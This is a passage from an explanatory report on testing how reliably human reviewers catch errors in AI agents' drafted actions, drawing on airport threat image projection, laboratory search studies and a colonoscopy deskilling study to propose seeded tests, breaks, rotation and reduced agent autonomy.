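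In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied breaking the federal law on employee benefits and denied that PxDx is an algorithm. The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, when they filed a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and the court had scheduled the trial for November 2027.

### How to run a seeded test

A company could try to measure its reviewers' catch rate by rechecking what they approved. In the earlier example, 1,000 employees receive 15,000 requests a day, 27 of them harmful. If the employees catch 80% of the harmful requests, they approve about five a day. To have a 95% chance of finding one of these, an auditor would have to recheck about 8,300 approvals, which would take about 280 hours.

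Seeded tests take much less time. The company places known errors among the real requests and counts how many the reviewers stop. Sixty tests take about two hours of reviewers' time, plus preparation time.

The planted errors should resemble the agents' real ones, so the best source is mistakes that auditors, clients or colleagues have already found. Some drafts should leave out something important, since omissions are hard to notice. A second person should confirm that a careful reviewer could spot each error from the available records. The drafts should read like the agents' usual work, or reviewers will recognize the tests by their style.

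Airports have used a similar method for years, placing test images in 1% to 4% of bags. At a rate of 2%, Ines would get about six tests a month at random times. The company would run 300 tests a day, adding ten hours to its 500 hours of daily review.

The software that carries out approved actions needs a list of the test drafts, hidden from reviewers, so it can block those drafts even if someone approves them. The company should first try this with a message that would do no harm if sent. As soon as Ines decides, the software should display a notice that the request was a test, along with the real draft for her to review. Otherwise she might phone a client about a payment that the company invented. Other agents should never see the test drafts, because they might copy the mistakes.

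A reviewer passes a test only by rejecting the action or correcting the planted error. If Ines rewrites the greeting but leaves the wrong amount, she fails the test. The company also has to track false alarms, because a reviewer who rejected everything would pass every test.

### What 15 out of 60 means

Suppose the reviewers catch 15 of 60 planted errors, or 25%. Sixty tests are a small sample, so the company should calculate a range for the true catch rate:

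range = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught (0.25), n is the number of tests (60) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 16% to 37%. If the company had assumed a catch rate of 80%, it wouldn't need more tests to know that the assumption was wrong.

The company would need more tests to know whether a remedy had worked. If reviewers caught 24 of the next 60, or 40%, the improvement could still be due to chance. With about 150 tests before and 150 after, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size.

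The overall figure can also be misleading if reviewers are much better at catching some errors than others. The 15 might break down like this:

| Planted error | Tests | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount or date | 20 | 12 |
| Breach of the client's contract | 20 | 3 |
| Missing information | 20 | 0 |

If 60% of the agents' real errors are omissions and the rest are split evenly between the other two kinds, reviewers catch about 15% of real errors, not 25%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* accordingly recommends that airports use a large set of test images representative of the items screeners have to find.

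### False guns in real luggage

Airports use a system called threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they suspect something and learn immediately whether it was a test. If it was, they examine the bag again without the added image. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, airports do this to show screeners threats more often, give them feedback and measure their performance.

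*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed nearly 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport had also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners found 79% of those. Screeners who did better on the projected images also found more of the real items, and one who scored a standard deviation above average would find roughly 85%. The tests therefore measure a skill that matters in practice, although the paper cites earlier research that found a modest link in one set of data and none in another.

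One person's score is imprecise, however. Buser and colleagues calculated that distinguishing good screeners from weaker ones with minimal reliability takes an average of 125 tests per screener. When a score has consequences for the screener, they recommend a higher standard that takes 214 tests. Screeners took an average of 345 tests every six months, but at six a month Ines would need about three years to take 214. An office should therefore use seeded tests to judge its review process rather than to rank its employees.

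The airport data can't show that the tests improve detection, because no comparison group went without them. Scores rose over the four years, but screeners may have learned to recognize the images. Buser and colleagues cite research in which screeners judged about a third of the images unrealistic. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn that artificial-looking images may undermine the tests.

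Better evidence of improvement comes from the laboratory. Becker and colleagues had people search for two rare letters among similar-looking ones, with and without extra planted targets. People found 68.7% of the genuine targets without the planted ones and 74.4% with them. Most of the gain was for the letter that made up 80% of the planted targets, which people detected 78.9% of the time, up from 70.5%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. So if a company plants only wrong account numbers, its reviewers may get better at spotting those but not at noticing what a draft leaves out.

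### Whether the tests distort what they measure

Becker and colleagues think planted targets help mainly because people come to expect more targets. If so, a test score will overstate how well people do when nobody is testing them. In the company's example, only one request in 556 is harmful, and planting errors in 2% of requests makes bad ones about 12 times as common. If the company tested its reviewers for one announced week a year, it would learn little about the other 51 weeks. Testing them at random all year would give a fairer measure, because the extra vigilance would become part of their normal work.

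Employees may also resent the tests. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the results in performance evaluations. Some airports reward or penalize screeners for their scores, and the European Union requires extra training for those who score below a threshold. But screening is a screener's main job, whereas Ines took a job managing accounts.

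Buser and colleagues did not measure resentment, so it is unclear how serious it is. A company can probably reduce it by announcing that tests will happen, revealing each one immediately and reporting results only for whole teams. Revealing the tests also keeps Ines from blaming her agent for mistakes it didn't make.

### Losing the skill to judge the work

Reviewers can also get worse because they no longer do the work themselves. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. Operators who only watch a machine get little practice at controlling it, yet they have to take over when something goes wrong, which is when the job is hardest. A more reliable machine gives them even less practice, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training their operators.

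Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents create the same problem. Ines can tell when her agent has misunderstood a complaint because she has answered hundreds herself. After a year of approving drafts, she may be less sure what a good answer looks like, and a new colleague who has an agent from the first day may never learn.

Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four centers in Poland. After the centers introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, the date of an examination determined whether doctors used it. The researchers compared examinations that doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those they performed without it in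 the three months after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |

The detection rate fell by six percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study doesn't prove that AI made the doctors less skilled, because it was observational and other things changed at the same time. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, and they may instead have got used to waiting for the highlight and searched less actively without it. Such a habit would still be a problem for a company whose employees have to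 work without their agents when a system fails.

Seeded tests can help distinguish loss of skill from fatigue. If Ines catches errors in the morning but misses similar ones in the afternoon, she probably needs fewer requests or a break. Rest won't solve the problem if she misses them at nine o'clock after a week's vacation.

### Friction, rotation and practice without the agent

In a position paper published in August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues proposed ways to keep reviewers alert and skilled. They didn't test the proposals, but there is evidence from elsewhere for some of them.

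| Proposal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Plant known errors | Improved detection of similar targets in the laboratory |
| Require breaks | Improved performance in experiments on long watches |
| Have reviewers answer before they see the agent's answer | No clear benefit in a trial with doctors, which planted no errors |
| Ask reviewers what an approval assumes | Apparently untested with agents |
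| Rotate reviewers between tasks | Common at airports, but apparently untested with agents |
| Have reviewers regularly do the work without AI | Apparently untested with agents |

Deliberate friction means making people think before they can approve something. An approval box might require Ines to say what evidence would change her mind, or to choose between two replies instead of accepting one. Mitchell and colleagues recommend questions like these for high-stakes moments. They also note early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to stop them from relying too much on AI, so many employees might turn the questions off if their company let them.

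Review sessions may need to be short. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research center for security screening, describes a study in which busy airport screeners began to miss more projected images after ten minutes. Screeners at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied changed position about every 20 minutes. Ines could split her half hour of reviews into two sittings, though nobody seems to have tested this in an office.

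Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between versions of the same task with and without AI, which wouldn't require handing Ines's requests to a colleague. For example, Ines could answer every client herself on Fridays while her agent prepared drafts that she couldn't see. When she compared the drafts with her answers afterwards, she would notice what each had left out. If she normally gets ten questions a day and takes three minutes to answer each, answering them herself would take half an hour a week.

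In the Polish study, doctors still did 47% of examinations without AI after it was introduced, which is far more practice than one day a week, yet their detection rate fell. If AI caused the fall, occasional practice may not be enough to keep reviewers catching errors. A company could test this by randomly choosing half of its teams to practice and comparing the two groups' results on seeded tests six months later.

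### What to do about a low catch rate

The company should decide what catch rate is too low before it sees the results. Suppose it requires at least 60% for changes to clients' bank details, and reviewers catch 15 of 60 planted errors. Even the top of the range, 37%, is far below 60%, so the company should act immediately. If the range included 60%, the company could run more tests before acting, provided that a mistake in the meantime would do little harm.

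If reviewers do well early in the day but badly after many requests, the company should escalate fewer actions. The escalation formula also supports this, because in the earlier example the threshold rises from a 2.5% chance of harm to 8% if the catch rate falls from 80% to 25%. The company can lower the threshold again if the catch rate recovers.

Adding reviewers helps when the current ones have too many requests and the company can't safely drop any. The company should divide the requests among them rather than have several people check each one. Two reviewers who each catch 25% of errors would together catch at most 44% if they missed errors independently, and it would take six to catch more than 80%. They would probably do worse, because the same errors tend to be hard for everyone to catch.

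If reviewers miss as many errors when they are fresh, the company should give the agent less autonomy. In the earlier example, a change of bank details has a 0.5% chance of being harmful, and a harmful one costs $50,000. If reviewers catch 80% of the harmful changes, the rest cost an average of $50 per change processed, and if they catch only 25%, the average is $187.50. Ines should then enter the new details herself if she makes fewer mistakes than the agent and its reviewers together, unless the agent saves the firm more than $187.50 per change. The agent could still collect the documents and draft the confirmation.

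This restriction needs to cover only the kinds of action on which reviewers did badly. To lift it, the company could run another 60 tests on practice requests. Reviewers would have to catch at least 44, the lowest score for which the whole range of uncertainty is above 60%.
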